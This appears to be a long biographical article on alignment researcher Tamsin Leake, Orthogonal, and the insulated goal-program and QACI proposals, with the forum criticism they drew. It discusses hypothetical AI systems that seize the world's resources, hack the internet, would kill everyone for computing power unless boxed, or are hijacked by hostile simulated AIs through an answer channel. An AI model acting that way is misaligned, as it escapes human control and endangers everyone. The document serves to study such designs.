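# Tamsin Leake (carado): alignment researcher and co-founder of Orthogonal

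## Leake's entry into AI alignment and first proposals, to 2022

Tamsin Leake is an AI alignment researcher who has published as "carado" on the forum LessWrong and on the blog carado.moe. Leake co-founded the research organisation Orthogonal in 2023 and self-describes as its head of research, "doing agent foundations". The proposal most closely associated with Leake is the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a goal for an AI written entirely in mathematics. In August 2022, before Orthogonal and QACI, Leake published two posts that suggested giving a very powerful AI only one job, running a particular computer program.

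### Alignment and agent foundations

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that its makers would endorse. Leake works on aligning superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every task. Researchers in this area often describe such a system by its utility function, a mathematical rule that scores outcomes or actions, and the system tries to maximise the score. To be aligned with a person, an AI has to rank possible worlds in the same order as that person does. In Leake's example, if Leake ultimately wanted only to ride a rollercoaster, an aligned AI would want Leake to ride it and would not want to ride one itself.

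On this view, great capability does not make the ranking a good one. Leake wrote that "an agent can superhumanly-optimize any utility function" and that this would hold even if objective moral values existed. A machine could ignore those values and make paperclips, and people would die because it pursued paperclips harder than they pursued what they wanted.

In a forum comment written after the 2022 proposals, Leake called the continued containment of an increasingly intelligent AI "likely a fraught exercise". In Leake's view, the aim should be an AI that keeps steering the world somewhere good once it is no longer contained. Leake thought the most likely outcome was that one AI would gain decisive control over everything else. The 2022 posts are already based on this assumption and look very strange to a reader who doesn't share it.

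Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, agents and good decisions are, aimed at aligning very capable AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of its central problems with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei stands outside the universe he acts on and can poke it to see what happens. Emmy is part of her universe, so her decision is itself a fact about it. Since she only ever takes one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose a better action over a worse one. She is also smaller than her world, so she can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. Textbook accounts of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei, but any AI that people build will be in Emmy's position.

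The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of the early work of this kind. In *Orthogonal*, the post announcing the organisation, Leake wrote that its members largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong, a community forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research. People post early, often unfinished ideas there, and other researchers criticise them in the comments. Leake's first proposals are posts of this sort.

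Leake thought theoretical work was worth doing even though dangerous AI might arrive soon. Some researchers had begun to act as though alignment would be easy, on the grounds that otherwise everyone was doomed anyway. Leake instead compared the case where alignment is hard with the case where it is easy, multiplying the probability of each by how much good one can do in it. Leake judged the hard case likely enough that the effort should go there. The comparison depends on having a plan with some real chance of working if alignment is hard, and Leake thought they had one.

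Leake does not explain in their forum profile or comments when or why they turned to alignment. They had designed software for a video game, meant to support people living together in a utopia, and had stopped work on the game by August 2022. The public record is also incomplete because Leake has unlisted some posts, out of concern that people were careless about exfohazards, meaning information that is harmful if it spreads even when it is harmless to the person who holds it. The dated record of their alignment work begins with a training programme.

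### Refine

Refine was a three-month incubator for conceptual alignment research, meaning work on what the problem is and what could count as a solution, as opposed to experiments on existing models. Conjecture, an AI company in London, hosted the program, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) lists Leake among the five members of the first cohort, which was to run from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Conjecture had advertised a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, and participants did not have to work on the company's own research.

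Conjecture argued that alignment had too few ideas and that the usual ways of training people kept it that way. Newcomers who learned from an established researcher also picked up that researcher's picture of the problem, while those who worked alone got almost no feedback. Conjecture also thought the field scared off good candidates with false entry requirements, such as knowing all the earlier literature or having a background in machine learning. Refine therefore copied start-up incubators. It offered a generalist mentor who could find the merits and faults in almost any approach, and it let participants choose their own.

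The programme opened with two weeks of reading and debate on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. Ten weeks of repeated drafting were to follow. A participant would bring an idea and go through its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with the mentor. If they saw a way to improve the idea, the participant revised it; if not, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Everyone published at intervals. In mid-September, adamShimi (2022) wrote in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* that the priority was generating and iterating on ideas, and that polish would come in October.

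Leake wrote both August posts for the first of these publishing days, at the end of the opening week. They are best read as a first pass at a framework. Neither contains any mathematics, and Leake claimed only that the idea felt "potentially more tractable" than most others they had seen.

### The insulated goal-program

The proposal splits the alignment problem into two tasks. One is to build a very intelligent AI whose only basic goal is to run a given program, which Leake calls the goal-program. The other is to write a goal-program that produces something valuable when it runs. Leake calls the AI's goal "axiomatic", a term Leake has explained elsewhere as a synonym for "terminal" or "intrinsic": an agent holds an axiomatic value for its own sake and does not want it changed, while everything else it wants is a means to such values.

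The proposal is attractive because the program is "insulated" from the AI running it. In most schemes, a superintelligence acts directly on the people and things it is supposed to benefit, so it may exploit any flaw in its instructions to get a higher score. If asked for smiling people, it may find a horrible way to produce smiles. In Leake's scheme, the AI is scored on running the program as written. Altering the program would defeat that goal, so its contents can be designed as if no hostile superintelligence were acting on them. Leake acknowledged that the AI might also run variants of the program for long stretches. Leake's only reason for thinking it wouldn't was that this would use computing power and "supposedly" gain the AI nothing.

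One way to insulate the program from the AI is to make it fully deterministic, so that the same start always leads to the same steps. The AI can then affect how fast the program runs and whether it runs at all, but not what it computes. However, a program sealed in this way contains no information about Earth or the people on it. Leake wanted to give it a record of the world from before the AI had changed anything, since the AI would already have influenced any later record.

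To run its program as fully as possible, the AI would turn all available matter into computronium, a science-fiction term for matter arranged to compute as efficiently as it can. Leake saw one advantage in this. A familiar worry about alignment plans is that a careful group builds a safe AI and then, six months later, a careless company (Facebook, in Leake's example) builds one that destroys the world anyway. The proposed AI would prevent this because no company would be left to build another.

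Earth would not survive the proposal either. Leake wrote, "i give up on the literal physical world around us". People, or at least their values, would survive inside the program, and Leake hoped people would be satisfied with deciding what runs on the computronium. Leake thought the program might be able to simulate Earth again if it could use quantum computers, especially if they can efficiently solve problems that ordinary computers can't.

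The split also reduces but doesn't remove Emmy's problem. The goal-program is smaller than the AI that runs it, so the AI can model its whole goal. The AI still has to reason about the outside world it is converting, and about itself as part of that world.

### What would run inside

Leake's second post lists parts, the most important of which is the "em", an uploaded human mind running as software. Ems could judge how well a situation satisfies human values. If they were copies of alignment researchers and engineers, they could also continue alignment research inside the goal-program.

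That is the simplest of the complete designs in the post, and it shows what the framework is for. Someone writes a program containing a group of uploaded researchers, a shared virtual environment for them to work in, and a great deal of time. Someone else builds the AI and switches it on. The AI takes over the world's resources and runs the program. The uploaded researchers then work on the same problem their originals faced on Earth, but without a deadline or competitors racing to build something dangerous. Once they work out what a good future looks like and how to build an AI that can be trusted with it, they put it into effect inside the program, so nobody outside has to write down what human values are.

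The design needs uploads, and nobody could upload a person in 2022, so Leake listed several substitutes. "Elves" are neural networks, or patchworks of software that include them, with a rough version of human values or some subset of human skills. They might be needed if brain scanning was unavailable, or if running them carried less risk of creating suffering on a vast scale than running uploads did. Elves could try to reconstruct actual people from a copy of the internet, and those people would then take over the research. If Earth could be simulated in reasonable computing time, the researchers could instead be extracted from the simulation without a brain scanner. The simulation might also make it possible to recover Earth's whole population and give everyone a place in the resulting utopia.

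In another design, elves work forever as inspectors. A search runs through possible programs to find worlds, and the elves keep those with good contents and discard the rest. Leake considered this design quite vulnerable. A search through all programs can turn up "demons", programs that work against whoever uses them, and an inspector that examines a demon-filled world is exposed to it. The insulation keeps out the AI that runs the program, but the program's own designers can still let in an adversary through such a search. Leake suggested adding a layer of ems or elves above any of these schemes, with the power to change or abort the plan.

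Leake liked that engineers could build, test and improve many of the pieces on the list separately, which nobody can safely do with a superintelligence. This is true of a virtual office or the software for a pleasant town, but much less true of the pieces that matter most. Testing a copied mind for a week reveals little about what a society of such minds would do after ten thousand years alone.

MIRI later came to favour some of the same elements in a different order. Its leading answer in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* was a worldwide halt to powerful AI, long enough for people to develop enhanced intelligence, uploading or some other way out of danger. In Leake's plan, the superintelligence comes before the smarter minds and provides the computers, so its goal has to be right before the researchers can start.

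### Objections and replies

The first post received four comments on LessWrong, and Leake answered none of them there. One reader was puzzled to see the loss of the physical world treated as a drawback. They had always assumed that humanity would convert the universe to computronium and live as uploads, and had never considered that people might care about the state of the physical world itself.

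Someone who had once favoured the same idea left a much longer comment. They wrote that it had been around for some time as "indirect normativity", which means specifying a process that will find good values instead of specifying the values themselves. They had since given up on it for several reasons. They argued that nobody can write the goal-program, because the obvious ingredient is an upload and uploads will probably arrive after human-level AI. They also argued that anyone who did have a faithful imitation of a human could do better by building a large hierarchy of copies that consult one another, and using their combined judgement to guide an AI directly. That would produce a first aligned AI and leave the planet intact.

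The commenter's next point was about the other half of the plan. Even with a finished goal-program, nobody knew how to build an AI that was motivated to run it or to adopt whatever goals it produced. Nobody knew what kind of mathematical object a goal is, either, so there was no agreed format for the program's output.

Another commenter disputed this, replying that, to a rough first approximation, the theory already existed as infra-Bayesian physicalism. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, presents a formal decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its key device, the "bridge transform", takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is executing. An agent of this kind can therefore have preferences about which programs run, which is the sort of goal Leake needed. The program might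 not need to report any goals back either, since the utopia could be inside it. The commenter warned that the inhabitants would have to be kept from building an unaligned AI that destroyed the utopia.

This responds well to the complaint that the goal makes no sense, but only weakly to the complaint that nobody can build an AI with that goal. Kosoy and Appel describe how an ideal agent would reason. Leake's two posts do not attempt to give a method for building a real AI that reasons that way and cares about one chosen program.

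The long comment also raised a doubt that progress in decision theory would not settle, which was that humanity may have no final goal that could safely be given to a strong optimiser. People might reflect on their values for ever without reaching a conclusion. The commenter thought it likelier that there would only ever be a series of improving approximations, each reliable within limits, and that an AI guided by them should optimise mildly and stay where its makers can still judge the results. An AI that consumes the planet in its first act is not optimising mildly, so if the commenter is right, the plan fails at the first step, however good the program is. Leake's position requires that the simulated researchers have something definite to find. Leake has argued as much in a separate exchange about whether values ought to change over time, saying that people drift and confuse their means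 with their ends, but should want to work out their axiomatic values and then keep those fixed.

Leake did argue with readers about what life inside such a program might be like, in the comments under *everything is okay*, a utopian story they have since withdrawn from LessWrong. In the story, an aligned superintelligence called Elua looks after the world. When one reader asked about children, Leake replied that their rules for creating new people allowed only copies of existing ones, because children were too hard to get right. When asked whether people who badly want families would be forced to go without, Leake said yes, if no alternative could satisfy them. But they said there might be many alternatives, such as merging the parents' minds into a new person who then consents to become reasonably childlike. They added that Elua might also find a way to make children viable.

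Another reader worried about people who alter their own minds and end up in torment, and proposed letting a few trusted friends restore them from a backup. Leake asked what would happen if the friends disagreed while the person went on suffering. Leake preferred to let people try things by default, have Elua roll them back when the suffering became too great, and keep one firm limit: "sorry, you can't go to sufficiently bad hell". The reader distrusted any central system with that much power. Leake also tended to dislike such systems, but thought a correctly aligned superintelligence could be trusted with the job and would warn people about the ways it might fail. This is a reasonable defence of the story, but it assumes that somebody has already solved alignment, which limits its use as a guide to building anything.

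Refine ran only one cohort, which finished in the autumn. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (24 November 2022) scores the programme zero out of five on its original goal of producing researchers with their own radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, though neither was a radical departure, and a third was still developing one. Of the other two, one had found an opportunity in field-building and the other felt they needed more training first. Conjecture did not say which participant was Leake. The five had published about 25 Alignment Forum posts in total, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

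## The QACI proposal and its critics, 2022 to early 2023

After Refine, Leake continued as an independent researcher and has mentioned receiving support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also paid for the incubator. Leake introduced QACI, which they pronounce "quashy", in October 2022. A first mathematical sketch followed in December, and in January 2023 Leake defined formal alignment, the wider approach to which QACI belongs. Many readers found QACI hard to follow, so in February 2023 Leake explained it again through a story about a user called Cindy. Commenters on the story argued at length about whether the plan could work.

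Unlike the insulated goal-program, which required uploaded researchers, QACI needs only a person who can sit at a computer for a day. The AI must then work out what that person would have written in other circumstances.

### Formal alignment and eventual alignment

Leake defines formal alignment in two parts. The first is designing a formal goal, meaning a utility function or decision process written entirely in mathematics, that leads to desirable outcomes when an AI pursues it. The second is building an AI that pursues it. These parts match the field's common distinction between outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the system to have that goal.

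Leake wanted a formal goal mainly because there is an objective answer to whether maximising it with arbitrarily great capability would turn out well. At the limit, the answer doesn't depend on which AI does the maximising. Leake calls a goal "eventually aligned" if the answer is yes. Leake later explained in *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* that such a goal is aligned "starting from a certain point", whereas other goals are aligned only up to a certain point.

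The usual fear is that an alignment method works while a system is weak and fails once it becomes much more capable. Researchers who expect this to happen abruptly call it a "sharp left turn". An eventually aligned goal should survive the turn, since extra capability only brings the AI closer to what the goal specifies. But there is no guarantee of safety until the AI is capable enough, and an AI with an excellent goal and a poor grasp of it could destroy something irreplaceable while it was still learning. Leake therefore also wanted "continuous alignment", which would cover this earlier period, but had only a tentative suggestion for achieving it, which was to control the order in which the AI gains its abilities.

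Several existing proposals fitted the definition, and Leake compared them by the "true names" they required, meaning the exact mathematical definitions of the concepts they used. The insulated goal-program needs a definition of running a program forwards. PreDCA, a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the AI adopts the values of the human who came before it, needs definitions of causality, agency and the AI's predecessor. The universal alignment test, by a researcher who writes as plex, presents the AI with the hypothesis that it is living in a simulation, to encourage it to align itself, and needs definitions of a simulation and of control over resources. QACI needs a way to identify a piece of data in a world and replace it with another.

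### The October version

Kosoy's PreDCA scheme inspired QACI. In PreDCA, the AI uses mathematics to work out its user's identity and utility function. Leake found it hard to predict whether the mathematics would identify a part of the user's mind that anyone would want in charge. QACI instead relies on the user's answers to questions.

The user sits at a computer, and the AI sends over a large file of random text. The user thinks for a day and sends a file back. The AI does nothing else until that file arrives. Then the rest of its code starts, with a goal defined by the answer the user would have sent back that day if the first file had contained a question instead. Leake calls each imagined question a "query". The AI might simulate the user in detail or make a rough guess, depending on how much accuracy was feasible.

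The user's day is over before the AI starts pursuing anything, so the AI can't flatter or threaten the user into giving an easier answer. Leake allowed one exception, for "weird acausal stuff", meaning influence that works through prediction rather than cause and effect.

Leake chained queries together because nobody can write down human values in a day. The first query asks for a utility function that represents human values. Each later query passes on the previous answer with a request to improve it, until one returns a file that opens with a set phrase, "okay AI, i'm done", followed by the finished mathematics. The AI only has to match that phrase letter by letter, not interpret English. The chains could also branch, with fifty working on the same problem from different prompts and one more combining the results. A file could also contain software, which later queries would extend to pass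 on their knowledge more efficiently.

### Cindy's gigabyte

Leake still recommended the February story as an introduction in the later *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, but warned that it was "not entirely up to date". In the story, Cindy knows how the whole scheme works, and it would fail if she didn't. She runs a program that turns noise from her webcam, and perhaps other sources, into one gigabyte of random data. This data is the question, and it appears in a text editor on her screen. After an interval, she produces an answer, then starts a second program that launches a self-improving AI, which grows into a superintelligence.

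Write QACI(s) for whatever the world would have contained in place of Cindy's answer if the question had been the text s. The AI's formal goal is to maximise the utility function given by

QACI("what should the utility function be?")

with enough spaces after the text to fill a gigabyte.

One reader mistook the random data for training data and objected that nobody could learn how a brain behaves from a single exchange, especially one made of noise. Leake replied that the data only serves to locate Cindy, like a set of coordinates. A gigabyte of webcam noise is so unlikely to arise twice that finding it in a model of the universe means finding the room, the computer and the person reading the file. Once the AI has located Cindy, it can learn about her by asking her questions or scanning her brain.

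At first the AI knows little about its utility function, though it can guess that a human would want the world kept intact. In the story, it "very carefully" hacks the internet and takes over the world. It may also print nanobots and turn large uninhabited areas into computers. It does all this to better predict the missing answer.

The Cindy that the AI predicts opens her file and finds a short English question instead of the noise she expected. She knows the scheme, so she can tell what has happened. She can return a mathematical expression instead of a finished utility function, and the expression can itself contain QACI, so she doesn't have to settle ethics by the evening. She writes down some first ideas and returns QACI(notes 1). To evaluate this, the AI must work out what Cindy would have returned if the question had been notes 1. This next Cindy reads the notes, adds to them and returns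 QACI(notes 2). The chain continues until some Cindy returns an actual utility function, which then becomes the value of every earlier expression.

No Cindy remembers the earlier rounds, and one commenter doubted that someone with a regularly wiped memory and a gigabyte of scratch paper would ever solve alignment. Another replied that a gigabyte holds about a billion letters and could perhaps include a link to a simulated wiki. The second commenter thought the chain should succeed with unlimited time if a human-level intelligence can solve alignment at all, but admitted that the argument relied heavily on this assumption. Leake's August plan had relied on the same assumption.

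### Accidents and hostile answers

The most detailed critic called QACI a minor variation on HCH, a well-known thought experiment in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The critic thought QACI had largely the same problems, and that a very long chain gave them more chances to occur. For example, at some point in millions of rounds, Cindy, the person answering the questions, might go for a walk and be hit by a truck, so that no answer comes back. A million rounds later, she might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard, and the AI would read the resulting gibberish as mathematics and maximise it.

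Leake responded by proposing a thousand Cindys instead of one. In each round, each Cindy would get a slightly different version of the question, and a neural network might discard missing or garbled answers before the next round. After the first step, this deals with accidents like the truck and the coffee, which are rare and won't happen to most of the Cindys at once. It helps much less with mistakes that all thousand would make. Leake accepted that some strange idea could take over the whole network, and said only that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

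The critic then raised a more serious problem. Each simulated interval takes place in a simulated world, and somebody in one of those worlds may finish building an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI might detect that it is in a simulation, break into the answer channel and tell the real AI to make paperclips. Leake conceded the point, writing "hmm. that's possible" and adding that they would have to hope it never happened on any simulated day. They wondered whether the thousand Cindys could check one another, but rejected the idea in the same sentence because the paperclip AI could hack the Cindys too. A day is a short time for such an AI to appear, but the chain repeats that day millions of times, and QACI is a plan for a world where somebody may be close to building one.

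Leake was also unsure whether random data would stop distant aliens from faking the entire scene to steer the AI, and suggested that cryptography might help tie the answer to a unique key.

The critic also asked what would become of the simulated Cindys, and proposed saving them to disk so that they could live in the eventual utopia. Leake agreed, adding that the AI could just as well recompute them later. If Leake were the user, they would probably accept the deletions anyway, as a small loss compared with a better chance of saving the world. But that would be only one person's consent, and a detailed simulation of Cindy's day might contain other people. In October, Leake had argued that a properly designed AI would care about what happens inside its own computations as much as about the rest of the world. This protects the people in early simulations only if the AI already has a good idea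 of its goal while running them.

### What Cindy would have written

Another critic asked what "would have" means in QACI, which depends on increasingly odd counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened under other conditions. Cindy's webcam noise has to be imagined as a question in English, and then as a gigabyte of notes from a day that never took place. If the theory of counterfactuals gives strange results in such cases, the AI's goal will be strange too.

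Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be "under-defined", because the mathematics would always return something, even if it located the data in the wrong place or inserted the new question badly. The critic said that wrong mathematics was the worry. They had skimmed Leake's supporting posts and found them speculative and reliant on a lot of machinery that nobody yet had. They suggested that the AI should instead remain uncertain about which account of counterfactuals to use and be guided by how humans would want it to reason.

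Leake disagreed, saying that carrying human intentions into that part of the reasoning seemed "difficult and wonky" and that accuracy should be enough. But until the counterfactual is correctly defined, the AI has nothing definite to predict accurately. Leake agreed that a good deal remained to be figured out and said they were making progress. Leake thereby conceded, for the time being, an objection to the one operation that everything else in QACI depends on.

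### Why the AI would be careful

Another reader was suspicious of the words "very carefully", arguing that if people knew how to make an AI take over the world without wrecking it, they would probably have solved alignment already. On this view, the hard part is getting an AI to do anything big safely, and writing down the perfect utility function is a side issue.

Leake answered that nobody would have to add carefulness separately, because the AI would know that it had a utility function but not yet which one, and could guess that its user would strongly dislike damage. The reader remained unconvinced, arguing that humans supposedly have the goal of making more humans and had still come close to destroying the planet with nuclear weapons. A third commenter objected that humans have no such goal and mostly want their families to survive. The reader's doubt does not depend on the analogy,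 which is a poor one.

In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leake argued more fully that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI will recognise a disaster as undesirable and try to prevent it, by shutting itself down if necessary, and that past some level of capability it will succeed. Leake then claimed that people can build an AI that reaches both thresholds before it does irreversible damage on a large scale. The first AI would be "one-shot", taking a single action, probably launching a sturdier AI of its own design, so it could think at length before acting. This makes Leake's position stronger than the story suggests, because an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to guess that people want to stay alive. However, Leake gave little reason to expect the AI to reach both thresholds before doing the damage, which was what the reader had asked about.

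After talking with Leake at length, one commenter added a note to the thread saying they were now mostly convinced that QACI was workable. They described the question as an "intentional glitch token", borrowing the name for odd strings that make language models misbehave. The AI can't infer the random data without exploring the world, and all its utility depends on that data, so it should be extremely cautious. Someone replied that an AI this cautious might never act, because it would never be certain enough of its goal.

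### Too many parts, and one missing

Some criticism concerned the kind of plan QACI is. One commenter respected Leake for the brainstorming but thought that clever schemes of this sort were "pretty doomed". They said QACI lacked security mindset, the habit of demanding a very good reason to believe that a system has no flaws rather than patching the flaws one notices. Another commenter replied that if the community dismissed every clever scheme because almost all of them fail, it would never find one that worked. A more specific complaint was that each part of the plan rests on an assumption, and an intelligent adversary can exploit any of them.

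Leake said they would love a plan without many moving parts but didn't expect to get one, and that QACI was not particularly complicated compared with other plans they had heard of. The comparison may be accurate, but it gives no reason to think QACI is secure.

The same sceptic's most immediate objection was that no one has any idea how to write Cindy's second program, the one that launches a superintelligence with a chosen goal. Leake asked what the sceptic would do with such a program. The sceptic wasn't quite sure, but would probably try to work out the utility function without simulating anyone, and might fall back on simulated humans if time was very short. They also expected research on corrigibility, which aims at AI that accepts correction, to have produced better options by the time anybody could build the program.

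The exchange partly supported Leake's case. The sceptic had no ready use for the program, and a goal that would be safe to maximise would be a useful result even if nobody could yet install it in a machine. Another commenter compared it to quantilizers, a theoretical design for AI that optimises only mildly, which counted as progress without solving the problem. But none of this answers the objection, because QACI is a proposal for what to put in the second program, which somebody else still has to invent.

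### Leake's own list

Leake's list of problems to solve or work around starts with "formal inner alignment", which means building an AI that maximises its formal goal in a practical amount of time, without a misaligned component taking control. Leake expected this to be much easier than ordinary inner alignment because the goal is formal and fully general. They also warned that progress on it could be an exfohazard, meaning information that is unsafe to publish, since it might help people build more capable AI.

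The next question is continuous alignment. Leake described it much as the critics had, asking whether a system would accidentally destroy everything of value before realising that it shouldn't.

Two more problems concern the random data, which Leake calls a "blob". The AI's hypotheses about the world are programs that compute physics from the bottom up, and nothing in such a program is labelled as a file on Cindy's computer. "Blob location" is the problem of defining mathematically what it means for that physics to contain the file. "Physics embedding" concerns how closely a hypothesis must match the real universe before the AI can find the right blob in it. Leake wondered whether the AI could search a program that runs all other programs, or whether it should accept only worlds that contain something like a full copy of Wikipedia.

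The December post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which drew no comments, describes some ways this could fail. The AI considers many ways of dividing a world into the question and everything else, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Leake feared that most of these divisions would return garbage once the AI changed the question, and that the garbage would outweigh the results from the few that worked. The search might also find other beings that answer questions, including hostile ones in the future. Leake proposed strongly favouring candidates that came causally before the AI. Arbitrary details of how programs are encoded could also distort the result, and the imagined user might not know what score to give an action. For both problems, Leake suggested having the user choose between pairs of actions, hoping that some of the noise would cancel out.

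The last item, "infrastructure design", covers which formal language to use for the goal, whether it needs a system for proving theorems and in which logic, and whether Cindy should write her answer in the same language. The two blobs would also need checksums, short codes that reveal whether data has changed. Leake considered these questions premature.

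## The founding of Orthogonal and its research plan, 2023

By early May 2023, Leake had announced Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation in Europe that would work on agent foundations, with QACI as its main project. Leake soon published a theory of change, explaining how the work was supposed to lead to a good outcome. Leake and Julia Persson, also at Orthogonal, then published a mathematical version of QACI. It had to define what someone would have written if they had read something else, which critics of the Cindy story had found missing.

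### The announcement

Leake signed the announcement as "founder of Orthogonal" and has used "co-founder" elsewhere. Leake named nobody else in the announcement, writing only that several promising researchers intended to work full time and several more were considering it.

Leake had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund but was still looking for funding for Orthogonal, and gave no budget. With enough money, they hoped to run a fellowship in which people who had shown an interest in the research could work alongside the team and see whether they fitted in. Leake might also take on people for engineering, management and operations. If Orthogonal could afford it, it would also hire agent foundations researchers with other interests, provided their results were likely to be useful, for example by supplying "true names" for concepts that QACI needed.

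Leake had large aims for an organisation at this stage, expecting "significant progress on ambitious alignment within short timelines (months to years)". Others in the field were trying to speed up alignment research with language models, an approach called cyborgism, and some hoped AI companies would hold back their systems to allow more time. Leake wanted Orthogonal's work to be the research that cyborgists chose to speed up and that the extra time was used for.

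Leake also promised caution about exfohazards. Orthogonal would use Conjecture's policy on internal sharing as a precedent, and its posts would be unlisted by default (Leake wrote "locked" on the donation page). Much of the work on QACI was public, though. According to *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of posts about the proposal, the research appeared mainly on Orthogonal's website, with discussion on its Discord server.

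Leake withheld discussion of how to build the AI. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents the mathematics as a conversation between characters from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. When Shinji asks how anyone would build an AI that could pursue such a goal, Misato checks the next room for eavesdroppers, and Ritsuko, who invented the plan in the story, moves on. At the end, Ritsuko asks anyone with ideas about this to contact her privately. The published plan therefore describes the goal in detail but includes almost nothing about the AI that would pursue it. This is consistent with Leake's concern about exfohazards, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge half of the programme.

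Leake hoped to discuss research and strategy with MIRI, which they thought had the most experience doing agent foundations inside an organisation. In the theory of change, they called MIRI the organisation most likely to collaborate. Neither post reports any agreement with MIRI.

### Working backwards from a saved world

In *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, published on 5 May 2023, Leake describes a method called "backchaining", which means thinking of an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives advanced AI, then asking what would have to happen first. It is meant to avoid years of work on questions that turn out not to matter. Leake's examples of such questions were what shape human values have and what GPT-4 wants. One reader replied that these were the questions they most wanted to answer, because such questions kept the subject tied to the minds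 that already exist.

Leake's account of how humanity could survive depended on a "strong agent pursuing a coherent goal", a system that steers the world towards one fixed end. In Leake's view, the AI of 2023 was not such an agent and barely had goals at all. But Leake thought further work on the same technology could produce a strong agent whose goal nobody could choose, and expected extinction to follow. Leake did not think making current systems behave better would prevent this. Leake's summary of the alternative was "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI", meaning that people would have to design a new kind of AI with a place for a chosen goal from the start.

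Leake argued that nobody had seen such an agent because an unaligned one kills everyone, so people only ever find themselves in worlds where nobody has built it. In the dialogue, Leake compares treating this absence as evidence that such agents are impossible to surviving Russian roulette twenty times and deciding that the gun must be broken. A reader of the theory of change objected that nobody can check what happened in other worlds, and added that the argument was unnecessary because plenty of people already expected powerful AI soon. Another reader, commenting on the dialogue, suggested instead that inventing a catastrophic AI may take a large minimum of computing power, experiments and research time, which humanity had not yet reached.

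The ordinary explanation fits the history of AI at least as well. Survivorship can make the absence of dangerous agents weaker evidence that they are hard to build, but it isn't evidence that they are easy to build. Leake's plan depends only on the prediction that a strong agent will eventually emerge from existing methods with a goal nobody chose, not on such agents being easy to build.

The remaining two steps make up formal alignment. The first is to write a formal goal, and the second is to design an AI that takes any such goal as input and acts on it. Leake wanted the goal defined mathematically because of what they called "ontology breaks". An AI's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to divide up the world. If its makers point to a concept inside the AI and tell it to pursue that, the concept may change or disappear as the AI learns or redesigns itself. A mathematical definition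 should keep its meaning. As before, Leake judged a goal by what an AI with unlimited capability would do with it. The real AI would only have to approximate that well enough.

Several readers doubted that mathematics could do this. One pointed out that philosophers still disagree about the foundations of mathematics, so an AI's understanding of them could drift as well. Another said their own morality relied on fuzzy recognition of features and would not compress into a formula, so they didn't expect a formula to work for an AI. QACI's formula is meant to identify a person and a question, and that person can use fuzzy judgment to work out the answer, so this second objection is less serious for QACI than for a goal that listed moral rules.

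Leake expected the plan to fail more often than not. They wrote that it would not save more than half of worlds, "or maybe even >10%", and that "we still mostly die". But they claimed that most of the worlds that do survive would survive because of this plan. Leake gave no calculation for either figure. They answered the objection that a wholly new design would come too late by saying that large AI companies might agree to merge and help once a convincing design existed, and that current AI could assist with the research.

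At the time, Leake liked the idea of governance and international coordination but thought AI was coming too soon for them to gain more than a few years. Even that would have been valuable to Orthogonal, which expected to make progress in months to years. Leake also worried that warnings might convince people, and even governments, that AI was impressive and lead them to join the race. One reader thought it would be reckless to release even a design its makers believed sound while computer networks and institutions were so vulnerable, and wanted people to strengthen those as well.

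### What Cindy would have written, as mathematics

In the February story, Cindy's final answer was a utility function for whole worlds. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson instead use a scoring function u, which gives each possible action a number from 0 to 1. An action, written a, is a string of bits, perhaps a command for a Linux computer. The AI is "one-shot": it receives a mathematical expression that defines the scores, guesses which action scores highest, returns it and halts. Its makers then carry out the action.

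This changes the case for safety. Cindy's AI was supposed to be careful with the world because it could guess that she wanted the world intact. The new AI's goal covers only the score of its output, not the world around it. Leake has Ritsuko warn that such an AI would kill everyone for computing power if it could. Its makers must therefore "box" it, meaning seal it off so that it can predictably affect things only through the action it returns.

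The definition of the scores begins with hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis, written α, is a possible starting state of a universe, together with the rules for computing what happens next. Leake and Persson treat each α as an input to a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer that can run any quantum algorithm. If physics is such an algorithm, some input produces our universe. Shorter inputs get a higher prior, the weight a hypothesis has before any evidence.

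Moments within a universe also have weights, which fall roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of computing steps needed to reach the moment. Under Leake's rule, a moment a million steps in has a weight of about 1 in 10^12. If the weight halved at every step instead, it would be about 1 in 10^301,030, which is effectively zero. A reader complained that one can't simply decide on 1/n². Leake had already conceded in the dialogue that other exponents would work and that "at some point you just have to pick something".

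The next step is to find the question blob, q, which is the random data that somebody actually generates. The search covers every pair of programs f and g that can take a world apart and reassemble it. Program f splits a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at one moment, into the blob and everything else, called τ. Program g combines τ with any blob of the same length to make a world-state.

For example, the blob might be the last four digits of a tiny universe whose entire state is 01101001. Program f then returns the blob 1001 and τ = 0110. To replace the blob with 0000, g joins 0110 and 0000, giving 01100000. Leake and Persson write γ for the function that performs this replacement, so γ(b) = g(b, τ) for any new blob b. They require f to recover both b and τ from the altered world.

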